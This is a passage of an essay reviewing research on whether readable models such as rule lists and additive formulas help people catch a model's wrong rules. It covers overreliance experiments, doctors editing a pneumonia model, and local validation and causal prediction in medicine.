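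The account predicts that an explanation won't change overreliance if using it takes as much effort as doing the task, which would explain many of the null results. Explanations that make checking easier should reduce overreliance, as should larger rewards for correct decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with explanations more often when good performance earned a higher reward.

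This is the best evidence that explanations can help people resist wrong advice, and it fits some of the other experiments. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds over a review, so highlighted words could not save them much effort. It fits less well with their finding that explanations made people less accurate when the network was wrong, because reducing effort would not by itself make people less accurate.

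One possible reason is that an explanation can change $p$ as well as $c$ in the same inequality. If the loan officer finds a rule so sensible that the apparent chance of error falls from 5% to 1%, a check seems worth only $20, so even the cheap $40 check no longer seems worthwhile. A convincing explanation can therefore make checking easier but less likely. Which effect is larger will depend on the explanation and the reader.

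In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) observed something like both effects in an experiment on fact-checking. They gave 208 people a language model's verdicts on factual claims and let them click to see the documents behind each verdict. Participants consistently used these documents and rated them the most useful source of information. In earlier work, people who had to follow links to outside pages clicked only 22% to 28% of the time. Participants who also received a written explanation used the documents less often, but returned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

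Anyone can check in seconds that someone has applied the Florida rule list correctly, but reading the list doesn't make it easier to collect the outcomes that would show whether it holds in another county. The cost-benefit account therefore gives little reason to expect readability alone to reduce overreliance on a rule that has stopped working, unless the rule contradicts something the reader already knows.

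### How far the results carry over to readable models

Participants could read a complete model in only one of these experiments, and that experiment did not involve following advice. The table shows what the participants saw and where the advice came from.

| Experiment | What people saw | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **van der Waa and colleagues** | One rule for each case | Small hand-written rule set, never shown whole |
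| **Lakkaraju and Bastani** | A whole rule set or a summary | The same rule set |
| **Bansal and colleagues** | Highlighted words or written arguments | Neural networks |
| **Mishra and colleagues** | Written reasons | Language model |
| **Spillner and colleagues** | Highlights, text or charts | Scripted advice, then a simple statistical model |
| **Kayser and colleagues** | Text, heat maps or both | Neural network |
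| **Spitzer and colleagues** | Right or wrong written reasons | Language model |

These results may not apply to readable models, because an explanation of a neural network may be unfaithful to how the network works. A pilot study by Bansal and colleagues offers some evidence that unfaithful explanations are not the whole problem. It used a simpler model that adds up a weight for each word in a review, and used those weights to choose which words to highlight. People again did slightly better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong. However, the model was still not fully readable, and the pilot had only 50 people in each group.

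The insulin experiment also suggests that the persuasive effect carries over to rule lists, since its rules accurately described how the system worked. A short rule is at least as easy to take in as a paragraph of text or a chart. If people can be swayed by reasons they barely read, it should matter little whether those reasons describe a neural network or a rule list.

Some differences also favour readable models. A rule list stays the same from case to case, so a user who sees it fail for one kind of patient knows which line to distrust next time. Explanations are produced separately for each case, and a user may never see what the model does overall. People can also reject a readable model before they use it, as most of the law students did.

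The experiments also differ from real use in the timing of mistakes. Most mixed occasional mistakes into usually correct advice at a constant rate. In practice, a readable but wrong rule can be right for years and then fail often when someone takes it to a new hospital, where users may already be used to following it. None of the experiments in the table tested such a change.

A direct test of readability would give two groups the same advice from the same small model but show the model to only one group. The house-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come closest to this design.

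## Whether readers notice that a rule is wrong

The main argument for readable models is that readability helps people find and remove wrong rules. If it does, it may be worth having even if it sometimes leads people to follow wrong advice. The best-known advocates of this argument are Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Rich Caruana, who worked on the pneumonia project.

### The argument for readable models

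Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that replacing unreadable models with readable ones would let people find flaws in models and data that they can't see now. Rudin thinks the switch would usually sacrifice little performance, because simple models often do about as well as complex ones on tables of data with meaningful columns.

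Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms the team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team made much larger gains by examining the results and reprocessing the data, because they found faults in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data arose.

Readers can also notice what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The Florida rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, and anyone who reads it can see that it considers only age, sex and earlier offences.

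Caruana's argument comes from medicine. The pneumonia team could have repaired the asthma error in its neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but it could not tell what else needed repair. Caruana and colleagues point to pregnant women, who may also receive prompt and aggressive treatment. A network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death and recommended sending them home.

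In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are true of the records but wrong for the model's intended use. He was giving his impression as an experienced researcher who develops readable models, and he cited no count to support it.

In its strongest form, the argument is that people can find and remove a wrong rule if they can read it, while the same error in an unreadable model stays hidden. For this to work, four things have to be true:

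1. The reader applies the rule correctly.
2. The reader sees what the rule implies for unusual cases.
3. The reader knows something that conflicts with those implications.
4. The reader acts on the conflict.

If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, a reader will catch and fix a wrong rule 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). But many people can read the same rule, and it may be enough for one of them to catch the error. If 20 readers each had an independent 10% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one would is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The real figure would be lower, because readers with similar training tend to miss the same errors.

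People can find errors in unreadable models too. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Rudin argues that this would never have gone unnoticed in a readable model, but the network's developers, Zech and colleagues, noticed it in theirs. The advantage of readable models is therefore that they can make errors easier to find, and how much easier depends on the four steps.

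### Applying the rule correctly

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about two readable models of diabetes risk, a decision tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list. For one question about the rule list, students had to work out that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree.

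The Florida rule list shows why this is difficult. Its first line predicts reoffending for all men aged 18 to 20, so their number of prior offences makes no difference. A reader who considers only the third line, which predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences, could think the number matters for everyone. In a decision tree, by contrast, each path shows all the questions that apply to a case.

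Across all the diabetes questions, students did better with the tree even though it was larger (p = 0.02). The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers had developed the method that produced the tree, and they had to adapt the answer options to each model, so the matching questions were not identical. Both models also approximated an unreadable one, although that should not affect how hard they are to read. A majority answered every question correctly, but about a third of these trained readers failed a question about which lines of a short list applied.

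In an earlier experiment with induced logic programs, people classified new cases more accurately after seeing rules that a program had learned from the training examples. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) built on this work by testing whether such rules could also do harm. They measured a rule's effect as people's accuracy on new cases after briefly studying an explanation based on the rule, minus their accuracy without it. A negative result means that the explanation was harmful.

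Participants played a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which they won by controlling three cells on one island or three of the same resource. For each position, they chose between two moves. A program had learned a strategy for winning, and some participants saw explanations of it in words and pictures.

One of the learned rules is to make a move that leaves the player with two "pairs" and the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs. Another rule is to make a move that creates one pair and lets the player apply the two-pair rule after the opponent blocks it. Both rules are short, but the second requires a reader to imagine several positions in a row.

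Ai and colleagues propose that a rule helps people only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which limits both the rule's complexity and how much a person has to keep in mind while applying it. Compared with people who learned without help, participants did significantly better when their explanations fell within the window and significantly worse when they fell outside it. The game had no noise, and Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to strategies that left too many possibilities to search and offered no shortcuts.

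In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), people understood some tasks better when they learned them in a particular order, and explanations of one task could improve their understanding of a later one. So a hospital might get better results by teaching its staff a simple rule before a complicated one. Both studies measured how well people used a learned strategy, not whether they would notice a wrong one. However, someone who cannot carry out a rule has little chance of foreseeing its results.

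These difficulties support the argument in *No silver bullet* (2023) that even decision trees and rule lists need explanations. The experiments also suggest that readable models are self-explanatory only to readers who can work through them.

### House prices and a visible formula

The most thorough test of whether people notice a readable model's mistakes is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

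The model was a formula that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added the results. The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with the formula either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which both formulas gave the same rounded price, with one exception described below, so any difference between groups came from how the model was presented.

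Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned their actual prices. They then saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The first ten of these twelve were ordinary and sold for about $1.2 million on average. The table shows the results for those ten.

| What people saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between their estimate and the model's |
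|---|---|---|
| **Two features, formula visible** | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| **Eight features, formula visible** | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| **Two features, formula hidden** | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| **Eight features, formula hidden** | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at predicting what the model would do. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, even though they could have used it to calculate the answer. A later analysis found that this difference was also significant. This is further evidence that people can apply a visible model only if it is short.

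The researchers expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it was a good idea, but they did not find this. All four groups with a model were more accurate on these apartments than the group without one, but all four would have been even more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions.

The last two apartments were unusual and tested whether people would notice a mistake. Both formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. One of the apartments, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, although they left little space for other rooms. The apartment had no actual price, but the researchers were confident that the model's prediction was far too high.

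People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The researchers had intuitively expected that seeing the formula would help people catch the mistake.

The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two formulas gave different predictions for it, both too high. People who saw a formula did not stay significantly closer to its prediction than people who saw only the prediction, but their estimates were less accurate. People who were given no model made more accurate estimates than people who were given one.

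A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all prices by ten to bring them closer to typical US prices. The main results were the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain them.

### Why the visible formula did harm

The third experiment had 1,000 participants and a different procedure. People estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and then had a chance to revise each estimate. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction, the researchers measured the model's influence as

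$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has gone halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. This time, seeing the formula did not significantly change how well people corrected the model's mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible reasons why the harm had disappeared. In the first two experiments, people had just guessed the model's prediction and may have stayed close to that guess. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed the prediction more accurately, so they guessed higher when the model overpriced an apartment. The other possible reason was information overload, in which a formula on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment's odd combination of features. Making their own estimates first would have led them to look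 at every apartment.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between these explanations. Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, so they had no such guess to stay close to. All of them used the two-feature model, with the formula either visible or hidden. Half also saw a message that flagged unusual apartments as possible outliers. The table shows average estimates for the apartment from the earlier experiments and for an even smaller one with the same number of rooms. The model overpriced both, so lower estimates mean people corrected more of its mistake.

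| What people saw | Three bathrooms, 726 square feet | Three bathrooms, 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula visible, no message** | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| **Formula hidden, no message** | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| **Formula visible, with message** | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| **Formula hidden, with message** | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected about $110,000 less of the mistake for each apartment, so their earlier guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one. This fits the idea that a visible formula takes attention away from the case itself.

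Overload may not be the right explanation, though, because the formula has only two features. People may have seen the bathrooms in the calculation and assumed that the model had dealt with them properly. Telling them that an apartment is unusual would counter that impression too. The researchers did not record how people reasoned, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

These results show that seeing how a model works doesn't automatically help people catch its mistakes. But the participants were members of the public in a short online task, and the model was a linear formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say the results might differ for experts or for other models, such as rule lists. The experiments also measured only whether people corrected a price, which they could do without understanding why the model was wrong.

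The way the researchers designed some of the unusual apartments supports the argument for readable models. They looked at the formula and saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They were looking for a weakness, knew how such formulas behave and did not have to price an apartment at the same time. The experiments tested only whether people notice a model's faults while making a decision, which is a different task from reading the model to find its faults before anyone uses it.

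### Knowledge that conflicts with the rule

Someone who understands what a rule implies still needs a reason to doubt it. The documented cases differ in how much a reader has to know:

| Rule or pattern | Knowledge that conflicts with it | Who is likely to have that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia** | Asthma makes lung infections more dangerous | Most people |
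| **A fungal nail infection points to a low risk of diabetes** | The two have no known connection | Doctors |
| **A machine balancing a pole on a cart acts differently depending on where the cart is** | The physics is the same everywhere on the track | Anyone who knows basic mechanics |
| **LDH of 365 or more predicts death from COVID-19** | The cut-off does not suit other patients or test kits | People who have local outcomes or know the local kit |

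The nail infection and cart examples come from the study by Bastani and colleagues. Their diabetes tree classified some patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A doctor told the researchers that these diagnoses had no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients with one of them had probably seen a doctor in the past year, and that doctor may have recommended ways to prevent diabetes.

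The data were consistent with this. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit to a doctor had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one visit. If a clinic used the model to decide who needed preventive care, it might withdraw that care from the patients who were benefiting.

This is good evidence that an expert can find a wrong rule by reading it. A standard list of the most influential features would not have revealed the problem, since none of these diagnoses was in the top 40. But the tree approximated an unreadable model, a random forest, and the researchers confirmed that the forest had the same pattern. So the case also shows that people can sometimes find an unreadable model's errors by building an accurate, readable approximation of it.

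The cart is an even clearer case because the reader knows that moving the whole apparatus a metre to the left should not change how to balance the pole. But the tree showed that the controller depended on the cart's position, probably because the simulated cart had always started in about the same place. Bastani and colleagues warn that the controller might fail if the cart started somewhere else.

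Readers are less able to tell whether a rule is wrong when they have no firm expectation to compare it with. In the pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues, risk rose suddenly at about age 67 and again at about 86. The researchers suggested that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they could not tell whether either jump was real. They did, however, find out why the heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The data contained no values in that range because whoever prepared the records had entered normal heart rates as zero.

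Seeing a model may also weaken a reader's independent judgment. In a small pilot for the third house-price experiment, people saw the model after each estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula began making first estimates closer to the model's predictions, even for apartments whose predictions they had not yet seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had absorbed the formula. This is useful if the formula is right, but someone who has learned from a faulty model how much a bathroom is worth will find it harder to see that the model overvalues bathrooms.

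### Wolves, huskies and unknown signals

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows how much it helps when the reader can recognise the wrong feature. The researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training pictures had snow behind it and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations that marked the parts each prediction was based on.

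| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the classifier** | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| **Mentioned snow as a possible feature** | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped nearly all the students find the problem. They needed no special knowledge to see that snow is not part of a wolf. But the students always saw the explanations second, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures again. The experiment also included only a bad classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would have made students distrust a good one too.

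*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) examined a harder situation, in which the person reading an explanation does not already know which misleading signal to look for. The researchers trained image models to rely on such signals and tested whether three types of explanation would reveal this. The explanations were mostly ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some also made a model appear to rely on a misleading signal when it did not.

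Both studies used explanations of models that people could not read directly. A readable rule would have to include the snow or the blur, so readers would not need to search for the feature, but they would still have to recognise that it is misleading. "If there is snow, predict wolf" is obviously a bad rule, but most readers would see no reason to object to "if LDH is 365 or more, predict death".

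Reading a model also reveals only the errors in that model. Caruana thinks that in the 1990s the pneumonia team missed the misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease because its rule learner produced no rules about them. Someone who read every rule and corrected the one about asthma could have wrongly concluded that the data had no other misleading patterns.

### Who reads the whole model

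People can act on a conflict only if they look at the model, which is difficult when the model is large. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so an expert who spent one minute on each would need about 75 hours. The researchers instead looked at the terms that mattered most for three patients. They accept that experts can't examine every term of such a model carefully, and suggest sorting the terms by importance.

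Sorting terms by influence, with the most influential first, can hide a dangerous pattern that affects only a small group. In 2025, Lengerich and colleagues published tests that partly address this problem, because a program can use them to check every risk curve for suspicious jumps and reversals.

Most users will probably never look at the model. In the interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that many people who use a model in practice never want to see it and prefer a simple red, yellow or green signal. They might ask for more only when the model strongly disagrees with them. If this is right, the benefit of readability depends mainly on the few people who inspect the model before others use it. Those people can make mistakes too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misused and placed too much trust in two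 tools for understanding models, one of which produces additive models like Caruana's.

### Doctors who edited a model

An additive model is easy to change once someone suspects that part of it is wrong. Each feature has its own curve, and Caruana and colleagues centre every curve so that its average contribution is zero. Removing one curve therefore leaves the average predicted risk about the same.

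Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, advises developers to keep suspicious features in the data, see what the model learns from them, and only then delete or edit the model's terms for those features. If developers removed asthma before training, the model could still learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing, where the pattern would be harder to recognise.

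*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit these curves on a screen. The tool shows how each edit affects the model's accuracy and which groups of patients it affects, and it keeps a record so that users can undo the edit.

Two doctors on the research team used it. One worked on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of 26,564 patients. The model gave children with a temperature of about 96 °F a higher risk than children at 95 °F. The doctor knew of no physical reason for this, so they smoothed out the peak. The predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104 °F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The doctor removed the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's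 risk.

The team also edited the pneumonia model, setting the effect of asthma to zero and smoothing the sudden rise in risk at 86. The model had given patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The doctors did not know whether this was a quirk of a small sample or whether people who live that long recover better. They feared that very old patients would be refused care, so they raised the risk to match that of slightly younger patients.

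These cases show that experts can act on what they read without needing to program. They also show that experts may edit a model out of caution when they don't know the right answer. Raising the predicted risk for the oldest patients is the safer choice if doctors use the model to decide who gets a hospital bed. If doctors used the same model to decide who was too frail for an operation, the higher prediction could lead them to deny those patients treatment.

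### Disagreement about what to fix

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. All seven had seen patterns in their own work that made no sense to them, and most already dealt with them by removing features or retraining the model. They liked the tool, but the researchers had recruited them from the online forum of a software package for additive models, so they were likely to be sympathetic.

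The seven participants disagreed about what to change. The loan model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little more. One suggested task was to raise the score of those with almost no debt. Five of the seven said the original pattern made sense, because people with little debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five changed it anyway. One wanted a consistent relationship between debt and repayment, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns, and one worried that the tool would let people add any relationship they wanted.

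Some edits had little to do with whether a pattern was right. Two participants said they had to remove strange patterns at work because US lenders must explain their decisions to applicants, and the explanations would otherwise not make sense. Such edits make a model easier to justify to its readers, but not necessarily more correct. Like constraints on direction, they can hide a fault in the data.

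A test score also can't show whether an edit improved the model. Caruana notes in his slides that the pneumonia model's high test accuracy comes partly from patterns such as the one for asthma, so removing them will tend to lower the score even if it makes the model safer. Removing a sound pattern, such as the higher risk for patients with cancer, will tend to lower the score too. When Wang and colleagues raised the risk for patients over 100, for example, the model wrongly predicted two more deaths among the 28 patients affected, and its overall accuracy on the old records fell by 0.04 percentage points. To find out whether the edit made the model better for deciding whom to admit, they would need outcomes from patients whose care depended on it, and they report none.

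## Checks that do not depend on how convincing a rule is

When doctors edit a model, they replace one pattern with another that makes more sense to them, and they can tell only from outcomes whether the new one is better. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued from problems like this that trust in a medical model should rest on how well it performs in tests, and that a blanket demand for readable models is a mistake.

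### London's case for trusting tests

London argues that people want explanations from experts because an explanation can be good evidence that the expert is right. A structural engineer's explanation of why a bridge will stand is good evidence that it will, because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors seldom have this kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without understanding how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood.

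Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London infers that where people know little about causes, a careful test of results is a better reason for trust than an explanation.

The last premise is that if a hospital picks a less accurate model because people can read it, some patients will go undiagnosed or have needless tests. London therefore wants regulators to restrict each model to the tasks for which evaluations have shown it to be accurate, whether or not anyone can read it.

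On this view, the asthma rule was correct for usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested. London adds that readable models can encourage such mistakes, because people who can read an association may take it for a cause.

This describes the error well but omits that the team found it by reading the rule, not by testing. The premise about cost also depends on readable models being less accurate, which Rudin disputes for data in tables.

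Another reply is that no test covers every future case. Suppose a rule makes no mistakes on 300 test patients but is always wrong about a group that makes up one patient in 300, such as pregnant women. A random sample of 300 contains nobody from that group about 37% of the time. Someone who reads the rule can work out what it implies for pregnant women even if the test included none. Some bioethicists add that a model's benefits depend on what doctors do with its output, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could help patients more.

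London's proposals partly answer the first reply. They include testing a model on varied data, searching for conditions where it fails, comparing it with usual care in trials and auditing it afterwards. These tests reduce surprises, but someone still has to think of the conditions to test.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue similarly that qualified experts should verify and certify the performance of neural networks and language models instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards. They exclude models that are readable from the start, so their argument doesn't count against reading a rule list. But their distinction between trust and reliance applies to rule lists too. Trust, as they define it, can come from familiarity or a sense of understanding, while reliance rests on consistent performance that people can verify.

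### External validation and repeated local tests

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place, time or population that was not used to build it. The testers leave the rule unchanged and collect cases with known outcomes from the new setting. They convert the measurements to match the units and test kits the rule assumes, apply the rule and count its mistakes.

A small test can expose a bad failure. Suppose hospital B, where a red sticker marks a meal plan, accepts a rule only if it is right for at least 17 of 20 local patients. The sound rule, which is right for 90% of patients, passes this test 87% of the time. The sticker rule, which is right for 50%, passes about once in 800 attempts. Rare outcomes need much larger samples. If 5% of patients die, a hospital has to follow about 2,000 patients to see 100 deaths.

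External validation exposed the weaknesses of a widely sold commercial model, as it had those of the Wuhan COVID-19 tree. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) describe a model for predicting sepsis from Epic, a supplier of hospital software. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The company then announced that it would fit a new version to each hospital's patients.

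Good results at three health systems had therefore been a poor guide to performance at the next hospital. Youssef and colleagues also cite a test of a mortality model at 179 US healthcare facilities, in which differences between the facilities' data significantly affected the model's performance. They point out that researchers often choose validation datasets because they are available, not because they resemble data from the places where people will use the model.

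Many models also use what the researchers call operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care. The red sticker is an extreme example. If a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, the researchers would want to know how that was possible.

Their alternative is *recurring local validation*. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", recording each prediction without acting on it, and compares the predictions with what happens to the patients. Engineers adjust the model to the local data, and the hospital repeats the tests for as long as it uses the model.

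One objection is that a hospital with no data of its own could adopt a model that had passed at a similar hospital. Youssef and colleagues answer that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can differ in equipment and procedures. For example, two such hospitals could use the two different kinds of LDH test kit.

*All models are local* suggests that external validation may not be necessary. The shorter article by Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, claims that it is insufficient. This is more defensible, because a rule that has already failed in several other hospitals is a poor candidate for a local trial, and the next hospital can find this out with almost no effort.

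The evidence for recurring validation is limited. It consists mainly of failures of the older approach and a study in which a few weeks of COVID-19 data were enough to adapt an existing model. A stronger test would compare hospitals that revalidate their models with hospitals that don't.

Testing also becomes harder once people act on a model's predictions. Suppose a rule flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die under usual care, and extra treatment saves half of them. The records then show 20 deaths instead of 40, so the rule looks less accurate because doctors acted on it. If engineers retrained the model on these records, it would learn to rate such patients as fairly safe. Running the model in silent mode, where staff don't see its predictions, avoids this problem only until the hospital starts using them.

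Even a perfect silent test would not have caught the asthma rule. If asthmatic patients do well because hospitals treat them promptly, the rule will pass at every hospital that does so. To catch the rule, a test has to estimate how these patients would do without prompt treatment.

### Predicting what a decision would change

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call this *prediction under interventions*. An ordinary model estimates $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of an outcome $Y$ for people with features $X$ under whatever care they happened to receive. A doctor who is choosing a treatment needs

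$$P(Y \mid do(\text{treatment}), X)$$

This is the probability of the outcome if everyone with features $X$ received that treatment. The word *do* marks a treatment that someone imposes, rather than one doctors chose for their own reasons. In the earlier invented table, asthmatic patients had a 5% risk of death under usual care, which is $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$. Their risk if sent home, $P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{home}), \text{asthma})$, was 30%.

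Including treatment as a feature and switching it on and off can give a wrong answer for this quantity. Van Geloven and colleagues demonstrate this with PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%.

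This is no reason for the woman to stop taking her tablets. People who take them are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is not in the model. The invented numbers below reproduce both of the model's figures for 1,000 people whose data in the model are identical.

| | Took medication | Had heart disease or a stroke | No medication | Had heart disease or a stroke |
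|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier high blood pressure** | 450 | 72 (16%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| **No earlier high blood pressure** | 50 | 3 (6%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| **Everyone** | 500 | 75 (15%) | 500 | 55 (11%) |

Medication lowers the risk by four percentage points in both rows, yet the totals make it look harmful. If $Z$ stands for a history of high blood pressure and is the only thing that influences both treatment and outcome, the causal risk is

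$$P(Y \mid do(t), X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid t, X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z \mid X)$$

Half of the 1,000 people have such a history, so the risk is ½ × 16% + ½ × 6%, or 11%, with medication and ½ × 20% + ½ × 10%, or 15%, without it. The model had these figures reversed, with 15% for medication and 11% for no medication.

Leaving treated people out of the data doesn't help, because the untreated people who remain are healthier than those who are deciding whether to stop treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a form of life support. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

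QRISK3, which British doctors use when they consider prescribing statins, was built without accounting for people who started statins during the study. Someone may have a low score because statins lowered the risk of similar people in the study, so a low score doesn't guarantee a low risk without statins.

The method works only if analysts measure everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and they can't tell from the data whether they have missed something. Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign treatment at random, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. The data must also include patients who received each treatment. The pneumonia database contained nobody treated at home, so no formula could have recovered the risk at home from it.

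Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state which treatment a prediction assumes. This takes little effort and would have been enough to rule out using the asthma rule to send people home. The paper's examples show how ordinary predictions mislead, but they don't show that patients do better when doctors receive causal predictions.

### Where equally accurate models disagree

A hospital can look for warning signs before it knows any outcomes. It applies every model in the Rashomon set, the set of nearly best models, to the new cases and checks where the models' predictions differ.

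The two invented hospitals show why this can work. If the sticker rule and the sound rule make errors independently, they disagree about 14% of patients in hospital A and 50% in hospital B. Staff can see this increase as soon as they have run both rules on hospital B's patients. When two rules disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the rate of disagreement. At least one of the rules therefore has an error rate of 25% or more in hospital B. Staff still need outcomes to find out which one, but they can start with the patients on whom the rules differ.

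Comparing two models also helps when both fit the training data perfectly, as the two mushroom rule lists did. If the lists classify a mushroom differently, nobody should rely on either one to decide that it is safe to eat.

The result depends on how much worse a rival model may be than the best one. In hospital A, the sound rule's error rate is 5 percentage points higher than the sticker rule's, so a margin of 1 point would exclude it. The remaining models might then all rely on the sticker and agree in hospital B.

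Agreement between models also doesn't protect against faults in the records. Lengerich and colleagues found the asthma pattern in every type of model they tried, so comparing accurate models would probably have made it look more trustworthy. The main drawbacks of such comparisons are the heavy computation and the lack of evidence on how often disagreement warns people of real failures.

### Rules that can abstain

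An ordinary rule list gives an answer for every case, however strange. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes FERL, a method whose rules can leave a case unclassified.

FERL grows a decision tree with gradual cut-offs. It draws many random resamples of the training data, finds the best cut-off in each, and uses the spread of these cut-offs to set the width of a transition zone. If an LDH cut-off of 365 had a zone from 315 to 415, a patient with a value of 340 would count as 75% "low" and 25% "high". A rule's strength $\phi$, the degree to which it applies, is the product of these weights along its path. The strength also fades to zero for values far outside the range of the training cases that reached the rule.

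Each rule then gives outcome $c$ support of $\phi\,p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the share of the rule's training cases that had that outcome, and assigns the remaining $1-\phi$ to "don't know". After combining the rules that apply, FERL keeps every outcome whose support is within the "don't know" amount of the best-supported one. If it keeps all possible outcomes, it abstains.

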